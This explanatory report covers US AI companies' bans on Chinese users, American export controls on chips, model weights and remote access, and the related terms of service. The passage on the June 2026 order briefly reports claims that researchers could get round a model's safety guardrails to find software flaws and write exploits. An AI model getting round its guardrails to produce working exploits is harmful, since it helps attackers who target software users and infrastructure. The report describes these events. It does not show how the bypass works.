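# Restrictions on Chinese users' access to US frontier AI models, and their effect on training data and competition

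## Ways of using a frontier model, and who blocks them for users in China

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models available at a given time. Three American companies make the best-known ones: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models that run it) and Google (Gemini). None of the three offers these models to the public in mainland China. OpenAI also blocks Hong Kong and Macau, according to Tech Edition's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access on the mainland*. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to Chinese-controlled companies wherever they operate, a rule it announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025).

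China has plenty of AI without American models. More than 700 million people there were using generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) by the end of June 2026, according to an official survey cited in ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Programmers in China still seek out American models because those models write better code, Jiang reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (2026).

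### The Chinese developers and their models

Six Chinese developers matter most here. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek is a start-up whose R1 model made it famous abroad in early 2025. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models. It raised about HK$31 billion in a share sale in July 2026. MiniMax is another start-up, and Xiaomi is a smartphone maker that also trains models.

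A trained model is made up of numbers called parameters, most of which are weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model without its developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but people can use a closed model only through its provider, the company that runs it and sells access. Most Chinese labs publish their weights, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, was then the largest open model in the world, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Beijing law firm 植德律师事务所. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves.

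Developers train a model's weights in two phases. In the first and larger phase, pretraining, the model gains general ability from an enormous quantity of text and other data. Post-training follows in smaller stages that shape how the model performs tasks such as following instructions or fixing a program.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer needs many of the teacher's answers but not its weights, and anyone who can send the teacher requests can collect those answers. Restricting who may use Claude therefore also restricts who can gather training data from it.

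### Four ways to use a model

The simplest way to use a frontier model is through a consumer website or phone app such as ChatGPT. The user opens an account and types a prompt, and the provider's own servers produce the answer. The provider can read the conversation and see the user's internet address and sign-up details. For Claude, those details are a phone number, an overseas payment card and a matching billing address, according to Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. The provider can refuse the sign-up or close the account later.

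Programmers more often use the application programming interface, or API, which lets software send requests to a model on the provider's servers and receive answers. A company might build its customer service desk this way and pay by the amount of text processed. The provider still runs the model, so it can flag a harmful request as it arrives and suspend the account that sent it. But it knows much less about the people behind the account. When a Chinese reseller relays a customer's request through a server abroad, the provider sees the reseller's address instead of the customer's.

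Providers can learn more about users from software that runs on the user's own machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs on the programmer's computer, and in March 2026 Anthropic added code to it that tried to detect whether a user was in China or had links to a Chinese AI lab. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* reported that, after outsiders found the code, an Anthropic engineer called it an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation and said the company was removing it.

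The third way is through a cloud company's platform. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and a business that already rents computers from one of them can add Claude to the same bill. The cloud company holds the customer's account and payment details. The model's developer relies on the cloud company to identify the customer, and their contract determines how much of the traffic the developer sees. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, relayed reports that Chinese companies, including the payments firm Ant Group and TikTok's owner ByteDance, had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services.

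When people run a model from downloaded weights, its developer receives none of their requests and has no account to close. Anyone can run Qwen, DeepSeek or GLM models on their own hardware without a licence fee, or pay another company to host them, which TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* gives as a reason American firms use them. The developer can decline to publish the next version, but it cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

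Chinese officials have made the same distinction for their own exports. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster then explained that the controls would apply to transferring the technology or deploying it on servers overseas, but not to foreigners using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps. DeepSeek and MiniMax had by then completed the registration for open release.

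### What China itself blocks

Both American companies and the Chinese state block users in China. The state has filtered the internet for more than two decades with censorship systems known as the Great Firewall, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*. People get around it with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route their traffic through a server abroad. China bans providing VPNs without approval, according to Human Rights Watch's *China Cybercrime Bill Entrenches Censorship Surveillance* (2026). The authorities mostly pursue suppliers, but South China Morning Post's *China’s VPN providers face harsher punishment for scaling the Great Firewall* reported that a man in Guangdong province was fined 1,000 yuan in 2019 for using a VPN app. A draft cybercrime law that the Ministry of Public Security published for comment on January 31,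 2026 would also prohibit tools and services that help people obtain foreign information Beijing considers illegal.

Under China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. An application that only calls a model already on file goes through a lighter registration with the regulator's local office. By October 31, 2026, there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications, according to the regulator's latest notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These figures count services, not distinct models or companies.

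An application built on Claude or GPT fits this system badly because the lighter route is for applications that call a filed model. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, adds that the regulator is more cautious about products that depend on foreign online services, because those services are outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack the content controls that Chinese rules require. Foreign ownership alone does not disqualify a company, since the seven AI services for mobile phones that the regulator announced in July 2026 included Apple's and Samsung's.

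None of this makes it an offence to use ChatGPT in China. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), a law firm's reading of the measures, found no provision that expressly forbids people or organisations in China to use an offshore service. Under Article 20, if a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the regulator has the responsible bodies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. Anyone who uses a model to serve the public, however, is a provider and must register separately, even when the underlying model is already on file. The police ministry's cybersecurity bureau reminded firms of this on December 6, 2026, according to 联合早报's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*.

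Enforcement likewise falls on sellers. In 2024 the regulator punished several website operators for offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT, Tech Edition reported. In April 2026 it began a four-month campaign against "disorder" in AI applications, with unfiled models among its first targets, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). By July the regulator had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products. That figure covers faults of every kind, including missing labels on generated content, so it can't be used to estimate how many products resold foreign models.

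*这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an article in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), reports that the operator of a Shanghai reselling service announced in May 2026 that he was closing it after police had held him for 37 days for illegally obtaining model access. A criminal lawyer told the magazine that foreign platforms' login checks and address limits count as technical protection, and that reverse-engineering a way past them could amount to breaking into a computer system under Chinese criminal law. On that reading, a Chinese court might end up enforcing an American company's block on Chinese users.

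Users have mostly received advice. On June 8, 2026, the Ministry of State Security warned that some resellers keep customers' data, sell it for model training or send it abroad unlawfully. It told people to choose authorised platforms, remove sensitive material and change their access keys regularly, according to the state broadcaster's text, *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (王, 2026). The ministry threatened no penalty for ordinary use.

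A month later a vulnerability database affiliated with the industry ministry denounced the tracking code in Claude Code as a "security backdoor" and told users to uninstall the tool or upgrade to a clean version. The advice to upgrade suggests that the state was not determined to stop people using it. Alibaba went further and banned Claude Code at work from July 10. Anthropic replied that users in China had never had permission to use it (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*).

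Qian wrote in spring 2026 that Beijing was "not today especially motivated" to curb developers' access to American models, and mentioned in her acknowledgements that she reached Claude from mainland China through a VPN. By August, however, the authorities were running a sweep of services that relay GPT and Claude. 田, in *清查AI中转站*, a commentary in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, expected the channels that small developers rely on to shrink quickly. Qian's judgement now looks dated for those who sell access to the models, though it still looks right for people who only use them.

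### Four aims that people run together

American officials and companies give several reasons for keeping Chinese users out, often together. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic cited legal risk, foreign militaries, distillation, and competition with American firms within a few lines. A measure that serves one of these four aims may do nothing for another.

Blocking military, intelligence and cyber use is the easiest restriction to justify but may be the hardest to achieve, because a small team with one working account can do harm. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a suspected state-aligned operation based in China. Its operators used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 to prepare dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations and Falun Gong practitioners, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). Anthropic's ban on Chinese users was in force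 the whole time. The US government restricted foreign access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws on its own, because of cyber risk.

Intellectual property protection aims to prevent copying. A White House memo of April 23, 2026 accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models through tens of thousands of accounts. An American company that copied models this way would draw much the same complaint. Because distillation requires many answers from a model, a provider is more likely to notice it than to spot one careful spy.

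Slowing rival developers is a broader aim, and it affects even companies that have copied nothing. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told Reuters in January 2024 that Washington was trying as hard as it could to deny China the computing power to train its own models, Silicon UK reported. Whether this aim succeeds depends on how good Chinese models become, not on how many accounts an American company closes.

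The narrowest aim is to comply with the law, which a company can do even if determined users still get through. That law may also be Chinese. Any company that openly served the Chinese public would have to register in China and keep its model's answers in line with what the measures call core socialist values.

Blocking a web designer in Shanghai who uses Claude to fix broken code does nothing for military security. It may remove one small source of answers that someone could have used for training, but it may also give Alibaba or Moonshot a paying customer and a record of everything that customer asks. The case for the policy depends on whether the restrictions, taken together, slow Chinese developers down or speed them up. Defenders say the restrictions slow them down, because a developer without steady access to the best American models loses both a tool for its engineers and a supply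 of answers to train on. Critics say the restrictions speed them up, because users whom American companies turn away take their money and data to Chinese companies, while resellers keep supplying answers from American models anyway.

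## What US export controls cover: chips, model weights and remote use

Until June 2026, no US export control stopped an ordinary programmer in Shanghai from using Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI barred that programmer under their own terms. The government's controls covered the chips that train and run AI models and, for a time, the weights of the strongest closed models, though the controls on weights were never enforced. The Commerce Department extended its controls twice in 2026. For 18 days in June it treated the use of two Anthropic models as an export, and in November it began requiring licences for large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

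### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations apply to "items", which can be goods, software or technology. Technology here means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. BIS can require a licence to export an item from the United States, to reexport it from one foreign country to another, or to make an in-country transfer, which is a change of user or use within a foreign country.

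US law can also treat sharing technology within the country as an export. An engineer in California who shows controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident makes a "deemed export" and may need a licence. According to SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, such an export can happen through a phone call, a webinar, a factory tour or access to a computer.

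Remote use of a model transfers neither its weights nor its code. BIS (2009) addressed this kind of service on January 13, 2009, in an advisory opinion on cloud computing, a letter that applies the rules to one enquirer's facts. It wrote that renting out computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the regulations, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore was not the exporter of whatever its customers produced on the machines, and it did not have to ask customers their nationality.

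BIS still treated a provider as exporting if it sent customers controlled software or unpublished technical manuals. It also barred Americans from knowingly helping certain countries build missiles, or helping anyone build chemical or biological weapons, even through a service that the regulations did not otherwise restrict.

Under the second opinion, in 2011, a cloud provider needed no deemed-export licence for foreign network administrators who might see customers' controlled files, because BIS generally does not regard the provider as the exporter of data that customers store and retrieve (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013).

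BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers online stores whose customers run a program on the store's servers and never download it. BIS reasoned that no software leaves the country, because the foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. DeButts (2014), a lawyer who summarised the three opinions that December, thought they together gave a complete account of how providers could serve customers abroad without a licence. Cloud companies built their compliance systems on that understanding, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

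This reasoning seems to apply to chatbots, since only the prompt and the answer cross the border. But BIS added in the 2014 letter that "there may be export of technology in this context", so an answer that explained how to make a controlled product might itself be a controlled export, even though the model never moved. BIS had also warned in 2009 that different facts could bring different obligations. The customers in the 2009 letter were storing data or running "pre-determined programs", which is different from having a model write attack software on request.

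### The control on model weights that never took effect

The Biden administration tried to control the models themselves in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that companies would need authorisation to send such weights to a broad set of countries, and that the control also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

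The rule would have restricted where a developer could put copies of its model. An American company would have needed permission to run its strongest model from a data centre in a country outside a group of close allies. The rule would not have applied to a user in China who sent requests to a server in Virginia, or to open-weight models.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Before then, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime, Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reported. Commerce's stated reason was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". BIS issued guidance about training in place of the rule. Supplying advanced chips to a data centre that trains AI models for a Chinese company was now a red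 flag, a sign that the supplier should investigate before going ahead. If such a model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, the foreign company that trained it could be added to the Entity List, the US register of organisations that need a licence to receive American items.

BIS took another 18 months to formally delete the weights category, which it did on November 19, 2026. The general restrictions still apply to weights, so a developer could not freely send them to a company on the Entity List or to a Chinese military-intelligence agency. Losing the specific control probably matters less than it appears to, because the big American developers already keep their best weights private and a licence requirement does little to stop theft.

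### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government on releasing frontier models. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a compulsory order to one developer. It was an is-informed letter, which privately notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a specified export. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly, mostly to tell makers of chips and chip equipment that they needed licences to supply particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

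The Anthropic letter was far broader. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that it required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. This covered access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports, another American company prompted the order by telling senior officials that researchers could get round the models' safety guardrails. Someone who did so could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

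Anthropic could not quickly identify which of its users were foreign, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. The 2009 opinion helps explain why the company was unprepared, because in it BIS told cloud providers that they did not need to ask whether users were foreign.

The letter rested on two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to its rules when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

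Lawyers doubted that either ground could legally justify the order. Both provisions require something to control, and Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as the thing being controlled. To count as technology, a model must be information needed to develop, produce or use some other product, and Mayer Brown pointed out that the letter named no such product. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, so it was not written with Claude in mind.

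The letter also treated remote use through an API as a release of the model, which contradicted the three advisory opinions that BIS still had on its website. Five months before the letter, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown took that as a sign that Congress thought the bureau lacked that power.

Commerce did not publish the letter or defend it publicly in any detail, but it could have made a case for it. An advisory opinion is not binding when the facts differ, and BIS had conceded in 2014 that a cloud service might export technology. A user who gets a working exploit from Mythos has received something close to what export controls exist to stop. This argument supports controlling particular outputs much better than controlling all use of a model, and it does not justify blocking a foreign lawyer from using Fable 5 to summarise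 contracts.

The order's worldwide reach was the hardest part to defend. Section 744.22 concerns named countries, but the order covered all foreigners, including Canadians and Japanese. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' hacking ability gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but called a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent". The requirement could be defended on the grounds that spies hide their identity and location. The suspected Chinese operation that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 had used Claude for months despite the company's ban. Still, locking out every foreigner to catch a few is a sweeping measure, and it fell hard on the companies that build the models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American labs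 are foreign-born, so the order shut many engineers out of their own employer's best models.

On June 26 Lutnick signed a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said this let it provide the model to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5, the model ordinary customers had been using. On the same day another developer released new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote that the administration had extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 30 Commerce lifted the order on Anthropic.

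By then, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, had sued. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, it asked a federal court to cancel the directive and block its enforcement, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded the authority Congress gave it. Lifting the directive ended the harm the company had complained of, but it did not resolve whether Commerce had exceeded its authority or prevent Commerce from sending the same letter again.

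Mayer Brown described two ways to read the episode. On the broad reading, BIS now believes it can require licences for any AI service that foreigners use remotely, and perhaps for the work of foreign staff who maintain one. On the narrow reading, BIS wanted to stop one dangerous kind of output and used the quickest tool it had. Events since then favour the narrow reading. BIS could have taken a more precise approach by publishing technical criteria for models of concern under a temporary category, 0Y521. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) lists no general rule on access to models between July and mid-November 2026.

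The order changed almost nothing for users in China, because Anthropic already refused to serve them. The customers who newly lost access were in allied countries and the United States, and some began looking for models that the US government could not block.

### Chips, and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chips have been the core of American policy since October 2022. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China or to supply them to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are going to another country. BIS (2026) reminded exporters of the second requirement in guidance of May 31.

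BIS loosened one part of the policy in January 2026, when it began considering applications to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, case by case. Among other conditions, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to American customers, and buyers must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Beijing then discouraged its developers from buying the chips to push demand towards Chinese suppliers.

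None of this settled how the controls apply when a Chinese developer rents chips. Suppose a Malaysian company buys several thousand Nvidia chips and a developer in Beijing trains a model on them over the internet. No Chinese company owns the chips, they never enter China, and under the 2009 opinion the rental is a service that BIS does not regulate. In Feng's report *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on such overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do.

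On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim rule to close that gap, effective three days later. In the rule, BIS calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. The bureau's announcement said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites this unusual credit line as evidence that agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule.

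Under the rule's new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The limit applies to the total that Chinese companies receive. Companies from Macau also count towards it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the other countries whose companies count, including Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Cuba.

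Twelve million TPP equals the full computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. Running continuously, 750 of them would need more than four years to complete 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have begun to control model weights. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough computing power abroad for experiments without a licence, but not enough to train a very large model in a useful time. The Diffusion Rule would have let companies order more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

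Several provisions make the limit harder to dodge:

- Separate sites count as one if they share resources and workloads as a single pool, so splitting the capacity between buildings does not help.
- A customer from a third country counts if it trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.
- If a data centre will not give its supplier enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use.
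- Data centres abroad that American companies operate get no exemption.
- A data centre that uses the chips only for recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, needs no licence but must report to BIS.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts using its existing chips for Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats this as an in-country transfer that needs a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this applies even long after the original export. Operators that were already providing such services have 90 days to obtain permission, until February 17, 2027 according to BIS guidance of December 1. The bureau will review requests case by case. Until it decides the first ones, it will be unclear whether the rule is in effect a ban or a registration scheme for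 large customers. People close to Zhipu and Moonshot have already predicted delays to the two companies' next models.

BIS added another licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion likely. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers. BIS also announced that an older rule had always covered sales for data centres where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half the computing power. It said suppliers that had read the rule differently should report themselves.

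The November rule has a stronger legal basis than the June letter because it is tied to a physical chip that BIS already controls, but that basis is still not secure. WilmerHale observes that BIS had argued for new legislation on remote access, apparently because it thought this was necessary, and then acted without waiting for Congress. The firm also found that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition a licence for a current operator would lift. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may revise the text.

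The provision on third-country customers comes closest to regulating the use of models. If a company rents chips abroad and uses them to provide AI models to a Chinese business, its computing power can count towards the limit. The rule's summary does not make clear whether providing a model means handing over a trained model or only answering requests. In either case, the licence requirement applies to the chips, and it does not cover a request from China to a model running in the United States.

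### A stalled bill, a suspended rule and the 1260H list

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over remote use. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. According to Crowell & Moring, it would add "remote access" to the activities BIS may license and penalise, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The bill itself would not forbid anything, so BIS would still have to write rules for particular items, and it has just deleted its only category for model weights. A Senate version has sponsors from both parties, including Tom Cotton and Ron Wyden, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

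Companies on the Entity List need a licence to receive American items, and BIS generally refuses it. The list has traditionally covered only the companies it names. BIS added Zhipu in January 2025, for example, but a separate subsidiary in Singapore that was not on the list would escape these restrictions. In September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50 percent. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30 and 20 percent.

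The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before the US suspended it from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce in which Beijing suspended its own export restrictions on rare earth minerals (Federal Register, 2025). The suspension and the truce both now run through January 10, 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule's return will probably depend more on the trade talks than on what Chinese AI companies do. If it returned, it would widen the set of companies that cannot receive American items, but remote use of a model has not normally counted as receiving one.

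Press coverage often mentions the Pentagon's 1260H list alongside these measures, although it is not an export control. Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Pentagon to name Chinese military companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, joined the list in January 2025. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing. Under section 805 of the 2024 act, the Pentagon has been unable to sign contracts with listed companies since June 30, 2026, and a year later it must also stop buying their products and services through other suppliers, with some exceptions. A listing does not forbid American companies to sell to the listed company or require them to get an export licence. An American AI company could sell Tencent access to a model without breaking the 1260H law, although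 the AI company's own terms might forbid the sale.

The table gives the position in December 2026 for a company whose headquarters are in China.

| What the company wants | Controlled? | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Yes, in any country | Licence required; BIS considers H200-class chips for China case by case |
| Rented computing power abroad | Yes, above 12 million TPP | Section 744.24, since November 19, 2026; existing operators need permission by February 17, 2027 |
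| Weights of a closed model | No specific control | BIS deleted category 4E091; the Entity List and military-use rules still apply |
| Remote use of a model | Not generally | Commerce could send another is-informed letter, on disputed authority |

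## Company terms: barred countries and barred owners

US law mostly does not restrict remote use of AI models, so the rules that keep Chinese users out are largely in the terms of service that customers accept when they open an account with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A company can set almost any condition, and breaking one is a breach of contract, which is not in itself a crime.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require businesses and programmers who use its API to follow the company's policy on supported regions and to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity. Anthropic can suspend an account if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules, and it owes the customer nothing for the interruption. It can also drop any customer on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

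Recovering money is much harder. A single arbitrator in San Francisco hears disputes with customers outside Europe. Neither side can claim lost profits, and the terms cap damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If an AI lab spent $200,000 in a year on Claude's answers and trained a rival model on them, under these terms Anthropic could recover at most $200,000, unless the arbitrator refused to apply the cap, which holds only as far as the law permits. Anthropic could also ask for an order telling the lab to stop, but that would have little effect on a company with no business in the United States, so in practice the penalty is losing the account.

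A contract also binds only the people who accept it. An account holder is responsible for everything that happens under the account and may not help others break the rules, but a programmer in Shenzhen who buys Claude's answers from a reseller has not accepted Anthropic's terms.

### Place, ownership and use

Country restrictions depend on where the user is. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where people may use its services. Using or offering them anywhere else "may result in your account being blocked or suspended". Singapore, Indonesia and Taiwan are on the list, while mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau are not. A Chinese student in Paris may therefore use ChatGPT, but a French tourist in Shanghai may not. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns travellers that they may have trouble logging in from an unsupported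 place, even with an account they opened at home.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) similarly allow developers to use the API only "within an available region". Google's list of available regions also omits mainland China and Hong Kong, but the page directs people in unlisted regions to Vertex AI, Google Cloud's AI service, since renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The developer API's regional rule therefore does not determine who can buy Gemini through Google Cloud.

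Neither list is a register of friendly governments. OpenAI serves Afghanistan and Myanmar, and Google serves Venezuela.

Of the three companies, only Anthropic has published a rule about ownership. It refuses organisations anywhere in the world if their "ownership structures subject them to control" from a place it does not serve.

 

Rules about use restrict what customers do with a model's answers, and they apply to everyone. An American start-up that trains a rival model on Claude's answers breaks Anthropic's terms just as a Chinese one does. Anthropic's business customers may not use Claude "to train competing AI models", build any other competing product, or resell access without approval. Google's developers may not use its API to "develop models that compete with the Services". OpenAI's business contract forbids customers from using OpenAI's output to develop competing AI models, apart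 from a "Permitted Exception".

Anthropic gives its business customers whatever rights it has in Claude's answers, provided they comply with its terms. A customer can therefore own an answer but have no right to train a competing model on it. The ban on training competing models is the hardest rule to police because the training happens on the customer's own machines, where the provider can't see it.

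Customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud signed a contract with Anthropic, under terms it issued in March 2024 (Anthropic, 2024). The terms Anthropic issued that September for Amazon's Bedrock platform took the same form. The ownership ban also applies to cloud customers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. Microsoft, by contrast, sells OpenAI's models on Azure under its own contract, so OpenAI's country list does not by itself determine who can buy them there.

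| Customer or use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| User in mainland China | Barred | Barred | Barred from the Gemini API |
| User in Hong Kong | Barred | Barred | Barred from the Gemini API, but Google says its AI services are available there |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group | Barred if Chinese companies own more than 50% or the group otherwise controls it | Allowed for some companies | Allowed |
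| Training a competing model on the answers | Barred | Barred, with a "Permitted Exception" | Barred |
| Buying through a cloud platform | Ownership ban still applies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds | Microsoft sells OpenAI's models under its own contract | Google sends users outside its list to its own cloud |

### How the rules tightened

China was already missing from OpenAI's list of supported countries in 2024, but developers there could still reach the API. In June, OpenAI sent them memos saying it would begin blocking their access in July. A spokeswoman described this as "additional steps to block API traffic" from unsupported regions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Moving to Block Chinese Access to AI Tools*, and Chinese AI companies immediately began courting the developers about to lose access. OpenAI was enforcing its rule more strictly but had not changed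 it, so a Chinese company's office in Singapore could keep using the API.

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on users in China to subsidiaries that Chinese companies had incorporated elsewhere, because those companies kept reaching Claude through them. Anthropic argued that who controls a subsidiary matters more than where it is located. Chinese law can require a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic thought a company would find it hard to refuse, wherever it operated and whatever its staff preferred. Anthropic also said it worried that a subsidiary could pass on what it built with Claude, or use Claude's answers to develop its parent's own models.

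Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned entities took effect immediately and also covers those with Russian, Iranian or North Korean owners. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* quotes Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works with the AI industry, calling it the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major US AI company.

An Anthropic executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue and accepted that some of the business would go to competitors, The Decoder reported. In a February 2026 statement quoted by NDTV, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue". Both figures come from the company, which gave no time period or method for either, so it is hard to know how much revenue it lost. Amodei also described the customers Anthropic had cut off as firms linked to the Chinese Communist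 Party, but the rule also covers majority Chinese-owned companies with no party links.

Anthropic probably gave up little training data along with the revenue, at least from business customers, because its commercial terms forbid it to train on their prompts or the answers they receive. Google likewise does not use paying API customers' prompts to improve its products, but it does use prompts from people on its free service.

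Within a year of The Decoder doubting in 2025 that the ban would matter much, engineers at two of China's largest technology companies were going to some trouble to keep using Claude. The Decoder had expected Chinese companies to keep relying on Chinese models until American models pulled further ahead.

### An ownership example

The percentage test covers entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 55% of a software firm in Jakarta. Local investors hold the rest of both.

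One way to read "indirectly" is to multiply the stakes along the chain:

0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33

Shanghai's economic share is 33%, meaning about a third of any dividend the Jakarta firm pays would belong to Shanghai. That is below the threshold, so on this reading the firm passes the percentage test.

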